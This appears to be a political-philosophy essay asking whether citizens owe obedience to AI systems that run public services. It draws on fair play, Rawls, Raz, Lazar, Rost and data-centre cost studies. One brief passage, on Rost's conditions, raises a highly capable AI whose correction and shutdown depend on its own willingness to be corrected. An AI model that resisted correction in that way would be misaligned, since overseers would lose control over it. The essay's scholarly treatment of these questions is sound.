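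People who take away someone's alternative to a scheme can't defend the scheme by pointing out that he now depends on it. Suppose Jones had his own well, and one night the committee filled it in, then handed him a rota for the new one. He has to drink, and while he uses the new well he probably owes a turn at the pump to the neighbours who had no part in the sabotage. The committee members still owe him a replacement for the well they destroyed.

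By the same reasoning, the claimant still shouldn't cheat on her form after the caseworkers have gone, because the money comes from taxpayers, most of whom weren't responsible for the dismissals. But when the minister tells her that there is no alternative, she can reply that there was one until the minister got rid of it. A later government that inherits the system is less to blame. It may keep the system running so that people get paid, provided it is also hiring and training caseworkers. If the last caseworkers had retired and nobody had applied for the jobs, the government would also be less to blame, although it could perhaps have raised the salary.

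A referendum makes this harder. If 55% of voters chose to close the caseworkers' offices, the claimant's fellow citizens are partly responsible, and those who voted for closure have little ground to object to her campaign to reopen the offices, even if it burdens them somewhat.

### Paying, complying and keeping the right to object

At most, the claimant has a duty to pay her share for services everyone needs, and for modest extras, even if AI runs them. She may also have a duty to follow the rules that make those services work, including some she thinks are mistaken. Klosko treats this duty as one consideration among others, so it is outweighed if obeying the system would mean doing something seriously wrong.

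She has no duty to give up her right to change the system. The critic Calvin Normore calls fairness "a powerfully conservative principle", because it requires people to support whatever practice happens to exist, even if a different one would have served them better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that someone who does her part may still try to transform the enterprise, perhaps even by civil disobedience. Klosko thinks a scheme can share its burdens fairly only if people have roughly equal rights to help decide what those burdens are. Nobody has such a right in any useful sense under the irreversible agency, so by his conditions the duty of fair play would weaken or lapse.

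The minister could say that giving up this right is the claimant's fair share of the burden, because a country that never expects to return to human caseworkers doesn't have to pay to keep some in reserve. But she can help pay for that reserve instead, as she does for a fire engine that sits unused most of the year.

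## Fair play when machines carry the burdens

In every case so far where fair play bound someone, other people had done the work. Jones's neighbours took turns at the pump, and residents of the threatened territory served in its army. They could tell a free rider that they had done their part and he hadn't. If machines pump the water and guard the border, it is less obvious who could make that complaint.

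### From one day's work to none

Suppose Nozick's 365 neighbours share a well instead of a public address system. Few people would then deny that everyone owes something. Running the well takes 365 days of work a year, so each resident owes one day. Then the residents buy machines that do a share *m* of the work. That leaves 365(1 − *m*) days for people, so each resident owes 1 − *m* days. If the machines do 90% of the work, each resident owes a tenth of a day, or 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If the machines do all of it, the residents owe no work.

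Suppose the AI system that runs the machines also makes rules about when each household may draw water and how much. Following these rules for a year burdens each resident about as much as a day's work, and that burden doesn't shrink as the machines do more.

| Share of work done by machines | Work each resident owes | Trouble of following the schedule | Work as a share of everything asked |
|---|---|---|---|
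| 0% | 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| 50% | half a day | 1 day | 33% |
| 90% | a tenth of a day | 1 day | 9% |
| 100% | none | 1 day | 0% |

At the start, the neighbours could each point to a day's work when they asked someone to do her part. When the system does 90% of the work, they can each point to only 48 minutes, and when it does all of it, to nothing. The system may also require more of people, since it can write a new rule with almost no effort. If the duty to do one's part rests on other people's work, fair play supports less and less of what the system requires.

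A minister defending the benefits agency's system could try to identify someone who carries the burden that seems to be missing. People may still carry it by paying for the machines or following the rules, or the owners and builders may have carried it, or even the AI systems. In each case we need to know whether someone took on the burden under shared rules, whether it falls fairly, and who everyone else would owe the duty to.

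### People still pay

If the neighbours' machines cost 36,500 a year, each resident owes 100. Jones would be just as much a free rider if he kept his 100 as if he had skipped his turn at the pump. Similarly, everyone pays taxes under the same law, and if the rates are fair, someone who evades tax wrongs the other taxpayers. But someone who has paid has done what the others did, so they can't claim that she must also accept whatever the system decides.

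Personal data fits the principle less well. Suppose the agency trained its system on two million old claim files. The claimants supplied the data and all taxpayers got the savings, but the claimants handed over their records to get their money, not to do their share in a joint scheme. It would be different if a health service asked every patient to share records and used them to improve everyone's treatment. A patient who enjoyed the better treatment but withheld her own records might be acting unfairly. If so, she would owe it to the other patients to share her records, but she wouldn't owe them obedience.

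The dismissed caseworkers probably carried the heaviest burden. The government put it on them because software could do their jobs, not under any rule for sharing burdens. A claimant who now gets her money faster may owe them something, such as a contribution to their retraining through her taxes, but obeying the software that replaced them would hardly fulfil that obligation.

### What data centres do to household bills

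People may also pay for AI through their electricity bills, and researchers disagree about how much American households have paid so far. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) find in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centres slightly lowered household rates between 2015 and 2024. States with cheap power may attract data centres, so a simple comparison of states could mislead. The economists therefore used the length of the motorways planned for each state in 1947, because fibre-optic cables tend to follow motorways and data centres follow the cables. They estimate that the growth of data centres from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rates by 6%. Their estimate from those years alone is about half as large, or nearer 3%.

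A new data centre can lower bills because much of what customers pay covers fixed costs. Suppose a network costs 100 a year to run and customers use 100 units of electricity, so the charge is 1 per unit. A data centre then uses another 25 units. If the existing lines can carry them, the charge falls to 100/125, or 0.80. If the network company needs new lines costing 50 a year and spreads that cost over all customers, the charge rises to 150/125, or 1.20.

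Other studies find that prices rose. Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, used prices from individual utilities and found that the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 raised household rates by 2.1%. The effect was smaller where utilities made better use of their networks, which fits the example. Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026), in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*, estimate that in the years since the AI boom began, a single very large data centre raised local prices by 4%, with bigger increases for households than for businesses. A local rise may disappear in a state-wide average, so the studies conflict less than they seem to, but they still disagree about whether prices rise or fall on average.

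The evidence that data centres raise prices is clearer in wholesale markets, where suppliers buy power. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimate that existing data centres raised American wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average. By 2028 the increase could be about 20% with moderate construction and 50% if companies build what they have proposed and use it heavily. Bills also include fixed costs, and Kay and his co-authors call the effect on those ambiguous.

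The largest sums are in PJM, the grid that covers 13 states and Washington, DC. Suppliers there pay power stations in advance to be available, and auctions set the price. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), data centres' effect on these auctions added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the cost of wholesale power from January to July 2026, or 9% of the total. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 a month more if its supplier passed on the whole amount. This excludes any effect on energy and transmission prices, according to Utility Dive (2026), which also reports that existing and forecast data centres added $29.4 billion to the last four auctions combined. Spread evenly over four years and the region's 67 million people, that is about $110 per person a year, though businesses, including data centres, pay part of it. Watten and colleagues'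 data end in 2024, before any of these four auctions affected bills, and the researchers warn that equipment shortages could reverse their result.

How much households pay also depends on who decides how costs are split. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 announced projects in Texas. In their main case, the projects add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs in the summer of 2030, or about $15 a month for the same household. The increase is 1.87 cents if data centres don't share transmission costs, and 0.92 cents if companies can build gas plants next to the data centres.

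These payments do little to help the minister. Regulators approve electricity rates under public rules, but customers can't easily tell what they are paying for. NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) cites a study finding that officials had signed non-disclosure agreements in 80% of the Virginia localities with existing or planned data centres. The power may also be going to a chatbot or an advertising business rather than the benefits agency. And if other customers are paying a fair share of the cost, the claimant does her part by paying her own bill.

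### People still follow the rules

People can give something up without doing any work. Even when machines run the well, 364 residents may keep to the schedule to maintain the water pressure. If the last resident showers whenever she likes, the others have a fair complaint, which the table above leaves out. The same rules apply to all the residents and may treat them equally, and she owes her restraint to the other residents, not to the system. Similarly, a claimant who reports her earnings honestly can expect other claimants to do the same.

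This gives the minister a duty, but it covers only rules that do some good when people follow them. If the system told everyone to wear a blue hat and 364 residents did, that would give the last resident no reason to wear one. And if the system frightened 300 residents into obeying, fairness to them wouldn't require the other 65 to obey. Some people's compliance obliges the rest only if the scheme is already fair and worth its burdens.

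Like Estlund's argument about promising to obey, this duty gets weaker as machines do more of the enforcing. If the valves stay shut outside each household's hours, nobody is holding back, so nobody can claim to have made a sacrifice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from Patrick Durning, who separates people who merely do what the law requires from people who do it because the law requires it. If both produce the same benefits, he argues, the benefits don't come from true cooperation, so fairness gives those who benefit no duty to obey. In response, the encyclopedia questions whether a society could last if its members saw one another only as buyers of government services who comply under threat. Under human officials, such a society may well not last, because police and courts depend on most people cooperating willingly. A government whose machines could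 check and enforce nearly everything would depend on this much less. It might then last without its citizens' cooperation, in which case fair play would give them little reason to obey.

### What do people owe the owners and builders?

Engineers gave up evenings and weekends to build the agency's system, and investors risked their savings on it. The minister could say that the claimant benefits from their sacrifices and owes them something in return.

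But they weren't taking a turn under rules that also bound her. The engineers worked for wages and the investors hoped for profits. The agency has paid the supplier with taxpayers' money or still owes it the contract price. A baker who gets up at four to bake has earned the price of the loaf, but that doesn't give him a say over what his customers do with their day.

The debt might instead be one of gratitude. Simmons thinks people owe gratitude only to someone who made a special effort or sacrifice for them, and not to someone who acted from self-interest. That rules out most suppliers. But suppose one company gave the agency its system free after a flood, lost money on it and sought no publicity. The claimant would then have reason to be grateful. She still wouldn't have to follow the software's instructions, because, as Simmons also says, benefactors have no special right to decide how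 others repay them. She might instead thank the company or defend it against unfair accusations.

The argument from sacrifice also applies to people the minister may not have had in mind. If the system learned from thirty years of caseworkers' decisions, the caseworkers helped build it, and nobody paid them for that. They have a better claim to a return than a shareholder who bought in last year and has already doubled his money.

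### If an AI system had interests

If AI systems do the work, perhaps people owe the return to them. This makes sense only if AI systems have interests, so that things can go well or badly for them, and whether any do is an open question. If none do, the work is no burden to them and they have no complaint against anyone who enjoys the results.

Suppose some future system does have interests. Even if its designers gave it no chance to refuse the work, people might still owe it something, as they do the conscripts who defend them. The more serious difficulty is that the scheme would be unfair if the system did all the work and got none of the benefits. People would have to give it something in return that was good for it, perhaps limits on how its owners may use it. After an epidemic, we may owe a nurse better pay and shorter shifts, but not control of the hospital. Letting the system decide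 people's benefit claims would likewise be a strange way to repay it.

### The complaint in reverse

Fair play can also count against the people who hand decisions to AI. A company that runs data centres benefits from a grid that other customers have paid for over decades. If it needs new lines and leaves households to pay for them, it is free-riding on those households. PJM's market monitor has made a similar complaint in economic terms, arguing that data centres should bring their own power supplies or accept cuts when power is short, to avoid "wealth transfer issues", according to Utility Dive.

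Households have no such complaint where data centres spread fixed costs and lower everyone's bills, as Watten and colleagues think they did on average until 2024. But they may have one later if the demand doesn't last. TechRadar's *The storm is here* warns that if a utility builds for data centres that then need less power than forecast, customers can keep paying for the unused equipment for decades.

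Several governments have tried to prevent this. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought commitments from large new users, such as minimum bills or long contracts. Ohio has a special data centre tariff that makes other customers less likely to pay for speculative projects, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* calls such measures "beneficiary-pays" approaches, a term that fits the principle of fair play well. In September 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill under which states would consider charging large users for the costs they cause. Its opponents in the Senate object that the protections are voluntary.

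A fair share is hard to work out, even with goodwill on all sides. Kury (2026), in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, points out that it isn't clear how anyone will calculate the costs, and that their full effects may take years to appear. For example, a new substation may serve a data centre and also take the place of equipment the town would have needed in five years. This uncertainty justifies making a cautious estimate and correcting it later, but not charging households the full cost.

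The agency's claimants can make a similar complaint. Suppose the system saves 50 million a year, or 2 for each of 25 million taxpayers. It also wrongly refuses 20,000 people, who lose 1,500 each, or 30 million in total. The country gains 20 million overall, but only because a small group pays for everyone else's savings. These claimants followed the rules that make the scheme work by filling in the forms honestly and waiting their turn. They can fairly ask the government to use the savings to find and repay them, which would still leave 20 million.

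The packer's complaint depends more on the details. If the warehouse system raises output by a fifth because it makes her work faster, and the shareholders take all the gains, she carries the burden of a joint enterprise and they get the benefit. The board may answer that she agreed to the job, but that is a fair answer only if she knew about the system and could have worked elsewhere. Otherwise she could reasonably ask for higher pay or a slower pace. The dismissed caseworkers may have a stronger grievance, but it isn't clearly one of fair play, because they lost their jobs and no one asked them to share a burden.

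This means that the people who chose the system, and those who gain from it, owe something to the people who bear its burdens. It doesn't entitle a claimant to lie on her form. Those who owe this obligation can meet it more easily while they can still change the arrangement. After data centres had added $23.1 billion to three of PJM's auctions, the monitor called the impact "significant and irreversible", because customers would be paying for it until May 2028. In the irreversible version of the agency, people harmed by the system's mistakes would have no such end date.

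## The natural duty to support just institutions

The minister's appeal to fair play weakens as machines take over the work and the enforcement. Another theory holds that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, because justice matters and people need institutions to achieve it. This duty doesn't depend on who did the work, or on anything the claimant has said, done or received. The minister could therefore argue that if the agency's AI system treats claimants justly, the claimant ought to go along with it whether or not she ever agreed.

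### Rawls's two-part duty

Rawls counts this among what he calls natural duties, along with the duty to help people in danger and the duty not to be cruel. A cruel person can't excuse himself by pointing out that he never promised to be kind. People owe natural duties to everyone, not only to those who share their institutions. Rawls's duty of justice has two parts:

1. People must support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them.
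2. They must help to bring about just arrangements that don't exist yet, at least when this doesn't cost them too much.

Rawls argues that people in the original position would adopt the duty to support just institutions, but it binds real people even if they have agreed to nothing. He prefers it to fair play as an account of what binds most citizens, because he can't see which voluntary act would have bound them or who performed it. Fair play still binds office-holders, so the minister is bound to the country's institutions by both principles, while the claimant may be bound only by the natural duty.

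To bind people, an institution has to be about as just as anyone could reasonably expect in the circumstances. In a reasonably just society, people should comply even with some unjust laws, within limits, so one wrong refusal doesn't release the claimant from the rules. But Rawls also holds that nobody can acquire an obligation to an autocratic or arbitrary government, even by consenting to it.

The theory gives the warehouse board less support. Rawls separates institutions we are born into from associations we join, and he bases the duty to follow an association's rules on fairness. Before the packer took the job, her only duty to the company, assuming it was just, was not to undermine it.

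Immanuel Kant had argued for a similar duty on different grounds. People who can't avoid living side by side will disagree about who may use what. Even if they all mean well, each will act on her own view of what is right, and none will be safe from the others. Kant concluded that they must set up common laws and courts, and may compel unwilling neighbours to join. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the only rightful constitution was a republic in which the law itself rules and "depends on no particular person". A machine that applies published laws might fit that description better than an official whose decisions vary with mood, but one that writes the laws doesn't fit it, because everyone then depends on the machine's choices and on whoever trains it.

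### The institute in Montana

Simmons objects that a just institution can't bind people merely by starting to operate where they live. He imagines a group in Montana that founds an institute to help philosophers. It uses members' dues to circulate papers, find jobs and pay unemployment benefits, and it does all this with perfect justice. The institute then expands eastward and asks Simmons for dues. He is a philosopher and might benefit, but he doesn't think he owes it anything.

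Rawls limits the duty to institutions that "apply to us". Simmons asks what "apply" means. If an institution applies to everyone it claims to cover, it could bind people who never joined it or accepted its benefits, merely by claiming to cover them. If it applies only to people who did join or accept benefits, the duty depends on consent or fair play after all. Simmons also objects that a duty to support just institutions doesn't bind anyone to one particular state. If France and New Zealand are both just, a New Zealander seems to owe France as much as she owes her own country.

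Simmons rejects the other theories as well, and concludes that most citizens have no political obligation. This position is called philosophical anarchism, but its defenders can accept that some states are justified and that people have ordinary moral reasons to do much of what the law requires. The claimant still shouldn't lie on her form, because she would be taking other people's money, but the agency's instruction not to lie gives her no further reason. If Simmons is right, the officials never had authority over her, so the handover can't pass it to an AI system.

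### Insiders, outsiders and a cake

In *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends Rawls. He begins with people who clearly don't belong to an institution. In 1985 French agents bombed a Greenpeace ship, the Rainbow Warrior, in Auckland harbour, killing an activist. French officials then hindered the New Zealand police, and many people believe they told the agents to lie in court. Waldron argues that obstructing the courts was wrong, although officials in Paris had neither agreed to New Zealand's laws nor benefited from them. The best explanation, he argues, is that everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere.

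People inside an institution owe it more than outsiders do. Waldron imagines a father who divides a cake equally among his five children. A neighbour's child claims a slice under the same rule. But the rule covers only the father's own children, and this is fair if the neighbour has already served cake at home. Waldron calls such rules limited in range. A person is an insider if part of an institution's purpose is to do justice to her claims along with other people's. New Zealand's welfare offices exist to settle the claims of people in New Zealand, who must therefore take only their share and accept the offices' rulings in disputes. A French citizen only has to avoid interfering with the offices.

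Waldron defends drawing a line at a border with Kant's point that neighbours are the people most likely to clash over land and money, and can't wait for the whole world to agree on common rules. He treats these limits as provisional, and is uneasy about pursuing justice among New Zealanders while ignoring people in Bangladesh.

An institution must also be just, effective and legitimate before insiders have to comply with it. Waldron calls an institution legitimate if there is a good reason to recognise it over any rival. Two welfare systems with different rules might both be just, but a country can't run both at once. Sometimes being the only serious candidate is reason enough. In other cases the reason is popular support, which selects the institution but isn't a promise to obey it. The people a majority outvotes must still comply, because they already had a duty to support just institutions.

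On Waldron's account, we have no duty to support the Montana institute because justice doesn't require anyone to give philosophers extra help. He accepts that we might have to send it a cheque if it helped homeless people who were entitled to more than the state gave them, and nobody else was doing so.

Simmons could answer, as the notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* suggest, that states made the rules that are limited in range and then gave themselves the job of administering them, much as the institute did. I think Kant's point answers about half of this objection. Neighbours do need common institutions, but that doesn't explain why a border runs where it does.

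The problem gets worse when an AI system writes the rules. It could decide that anyone who cares for a claimant must report their own earnings, and then tell the carers that, as insiders, they have a duty to obey it. Parliament could do the same, but carers can vote against a government that does.

### Does the duty survive the handover?

The claimant may have had a duty to comply with the old agency because it passed Waldron's three tests. The automated agency has to pass them too, even if its letters look the same.

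Justice still requires paying people who can't support themselves, whoever decides the claims. But the way the agency decides them may have become unjust, for instance if the system wrongly refuses people with irregular work far more often than others. Waldron adds that most of us think an institution is just only if the people under it can settle their disagreements about justice by voting. The revocable agency can pass this test, but the irreversible one fails it even if every payment is correct.

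The system will probably be effective, and if the handover is irreversible, it will have no rival. But being the only candidate is a reason to choose an institution only if it is already just.

Recognition can also become unclear after the handover. Suppose the supplier's update changes who counts as part of a household. Parliament votes to restore the old definition, but the system keeps using the new one. The supplier and parliament are now rival authorities, and there is much better reason to recognise parliament. The claimant should fill in her form using parliament's definition, even though the supplier's determines her payment.

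### Following a better judge

Joseph Raz offers a different reason to obey, based on how good an authority's judgement is. It is the strongest argument for obeying a highly capable AI. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer is that authority is a service, which helps people do what they already have reason to do. It has to meet two main conditions:

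1. A person conforms better to the reasons that apply to her if she follows the authority's directives than if she tries to follow those reasons directly.
2. The matter is one where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself.

Suppose a self-employed claimant has to sort 100 payments into those that count as earnings and those that don't. On her own she gets 80 right, while the system gets 95. If she follows the system only when she agrees with it, she is following her own judgement every time, and she gets 80. To get 95 she has to follow it even when she disagrees. She doesn't need to know how it works, as long as she has good evidence of its record. She can still correct an obvious slip, such as a payment it has counted twice.

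This kind of authority varies from person to person. An accountant who gets 98 right on her own has no reason to defer, so the argument can't easily support one rule for all claimants. The argument also fits instructions better than refusals. An official who has to decide a claim may do better by following the system, which gives him a reason to defer to it. But if the system refuses an eligible claimant, accepting its decision doesn't help her do anything she had reason to do, except perhaps support a scheme that is usually right.

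Raz's second condition limits an authority however skilled it is. Even if a system could predict very accurately whom the claimant would be happiest with, she would have no duty to marry him. It is less clear whether the condition protects political decisions, since no voter decides benefits policy on her own. To protect them, it would have to cover the value of deciding together. Rost draws on a similar idea, that communities may reasonably prefer to govern themselves even when a higher body would get better results.

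Estlund asks experts what makes them boss, and the question also challenges Raz. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but says it lacks authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally.

A defender of Raz could reply that if following someone helps you act on your own reasons, it is odd to object to who they are. That seems right about sorting payments, which has correct answers. It is much less convincing when citizens disagree about how to divide money between people who are ill and people who are out of work, because nobody can show that the system gets 95 of those questions right without first taking a side.

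### Power that people can check

Even a system with a good claim to authority may have to show that it has one. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those who hold power have a right to it and use it properly. He calls this the publicity requirement.

In Lazar's example, a town appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter you didn't drop. She is a constable but can't prove it. Lazar thinks the town has tried to give her authority and failed. He compares authorising someone to consenting, since people need to know what they are authorising and whether they have since withdrawn their authorisation.

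Lazar also argues that if you can't tell whether the powerful are treating you as an equal, then they aren't. This goes too far, because an official could treat everyone as an equal in secret. But citizens couldn't hold her to it, and that is enough to support his conclusion.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to send thousands of people notices claiming that the government had overpaid their benefits. A class action later revealed that the system had averaged their incomes. Suppose someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if she earned 1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Lazar says the system should not have used this rule. Anyone who knew about the rule could have seen the problem without understanding any software.

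The agency wouldn't have to explain every decision to every claimant. Lazar thinks it owes explanations mainly to the political community, and mostly about the system as a whole:

- which rules it applies, and what data it learned from
- whether it treats like cases alike
- whether a trivial change to a form would reverse the result
- who authorised it, and who answers for its mistakes

Where publishing the details would help fraudsters, the agency could explain them to members of parliament in private.

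One might object that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose an effective drug over a less effective one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that researchers can test the drug in trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who want them to get better. But a government that saves money on every refusal doesn't share the claimant's interests, and no trial can establish how much she deserves.

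### When nobody can keep up

Rost considers a system much more capable than the agency's, and far more capable than any human institution. It has a limited mandate that people can formally revoke, and it is at least trying to do its job. Rost sets six conditions for giving such a system a role in government, and holds that failing any one rules the arrangement out. Rost tests each condition on a human institution.

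| Condition | Human test case | What goes wrong when the gap is very large |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The COMPAS risk tool in sentencing | Citizens can't follow the reasons even with full access to them |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers can't judge the system's answers or be sure that sanctions work |
| Correction and shutdown | Roman dictators | People may depend on the system's willingness to be corrected |
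| Freedom from domination | The European Commission | The system could interfere at will, and people couldn't effectively contest it |
| Limited scope | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its better results are always a reason to widen its mandate |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | So much depends on one system that its failure could be catastrophic |

Rost thinks better design might solve the problems of scope and resilience, for example by using several systems that check one another. Accountability and correction depend partly on technical progress. The problems of legitimacy and domination need new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds.

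Checks on human institutions can also fail independently of one another. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one next time. If three independent checks each miss one serious mistake in ten, only one in a thousand will get past all three. If all three checks rely on the same officials' ability to understand the system, as many as one in ten could get past them.

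Raz's argument, which Rost considers the most promising route to legitimacy for AI, has the same weakness because it requires people who can judge the system's record for themselves. Suppose successful appeals against the agency fall from 2,000 a year to 500. The system may be making fewer mistakes, or its refusal letters may be discouraging people from appealing. The agency could find out by having caseworkers decide a random sample of 1,000 claims again, but only if it still employs caseworkers.

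A critic could say that a superhuman ruler is bound to fail conditions taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the conditions aren't rigged, because human institutions pass some of them and fail others. That doesn't show they are the right conditions for a non-human ruler. Someone who cares only about results might drop several of them, but would still need a way to find out what the results were.

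### Supporting a system nobody can replace

Even if the irreversible agency pays everyone correctly and publishes its rules in plain language, it still denies people a vote that could change anything, so by Waldron's standard it isn't fully just. The minister could cite Rawls's phrase about what is reasonable to expect in the circumstances, since with the caseworkers gone, this system may be the most just one available.

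That argument has some force while millions of people depend on the system for their payments. The claimant would wrong them by sabotaging the software, and so would a hacker in another country. But the government created this dependence, and it needn't last. The second part of Rawls's duty requires citizens to help establish more just arrangements when they can do so without too much burden on themselves. The duty that protects the system for now would therefore also require people to help make it replaceable, by training new caseworkers and supporting politicians who will pay for them.

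The duty to comply might eventually become unnecessary. Lazar imagines a virtual world, Pre-Emptopolis, whose software makes it impossible to break the rules. Nobody there needs a duty to obey, but people can still ask what gave the designers the right to decide what is possible. If the agency's checks ever came close to this, the claimant would have just as much reason to ask who may write the rules.

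The second part of the duty can also count in favour of AI. Suppose human officials wrongly refuse 20,000 people a year, and a revocable AI system would cut that to 5,000. Parliament approves a trial that requires the claimant only to spend an hour checking her records. If she refuses only because she dislikes computers, she is failing to help 15,000 people, although helping would burden her very little. She may still campaign for hiring more caseworkers if she thinks that would be fairer, since the duty to further justice doesn't require her to support whatever the government proposes.

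It would be very hard to extend this duty to accepting an irreversible handover. Rawls limits the duty to what people can do without sacrificing too much, and permanently losing any say over how the state treats them is a large sacrifice. As in an emergency, the government would also have to show that no revocable system would work. Even then, the claimant's duty would last only as long as the irreversible system stayed just, and she would need some way of knowing when it had stopped being just.
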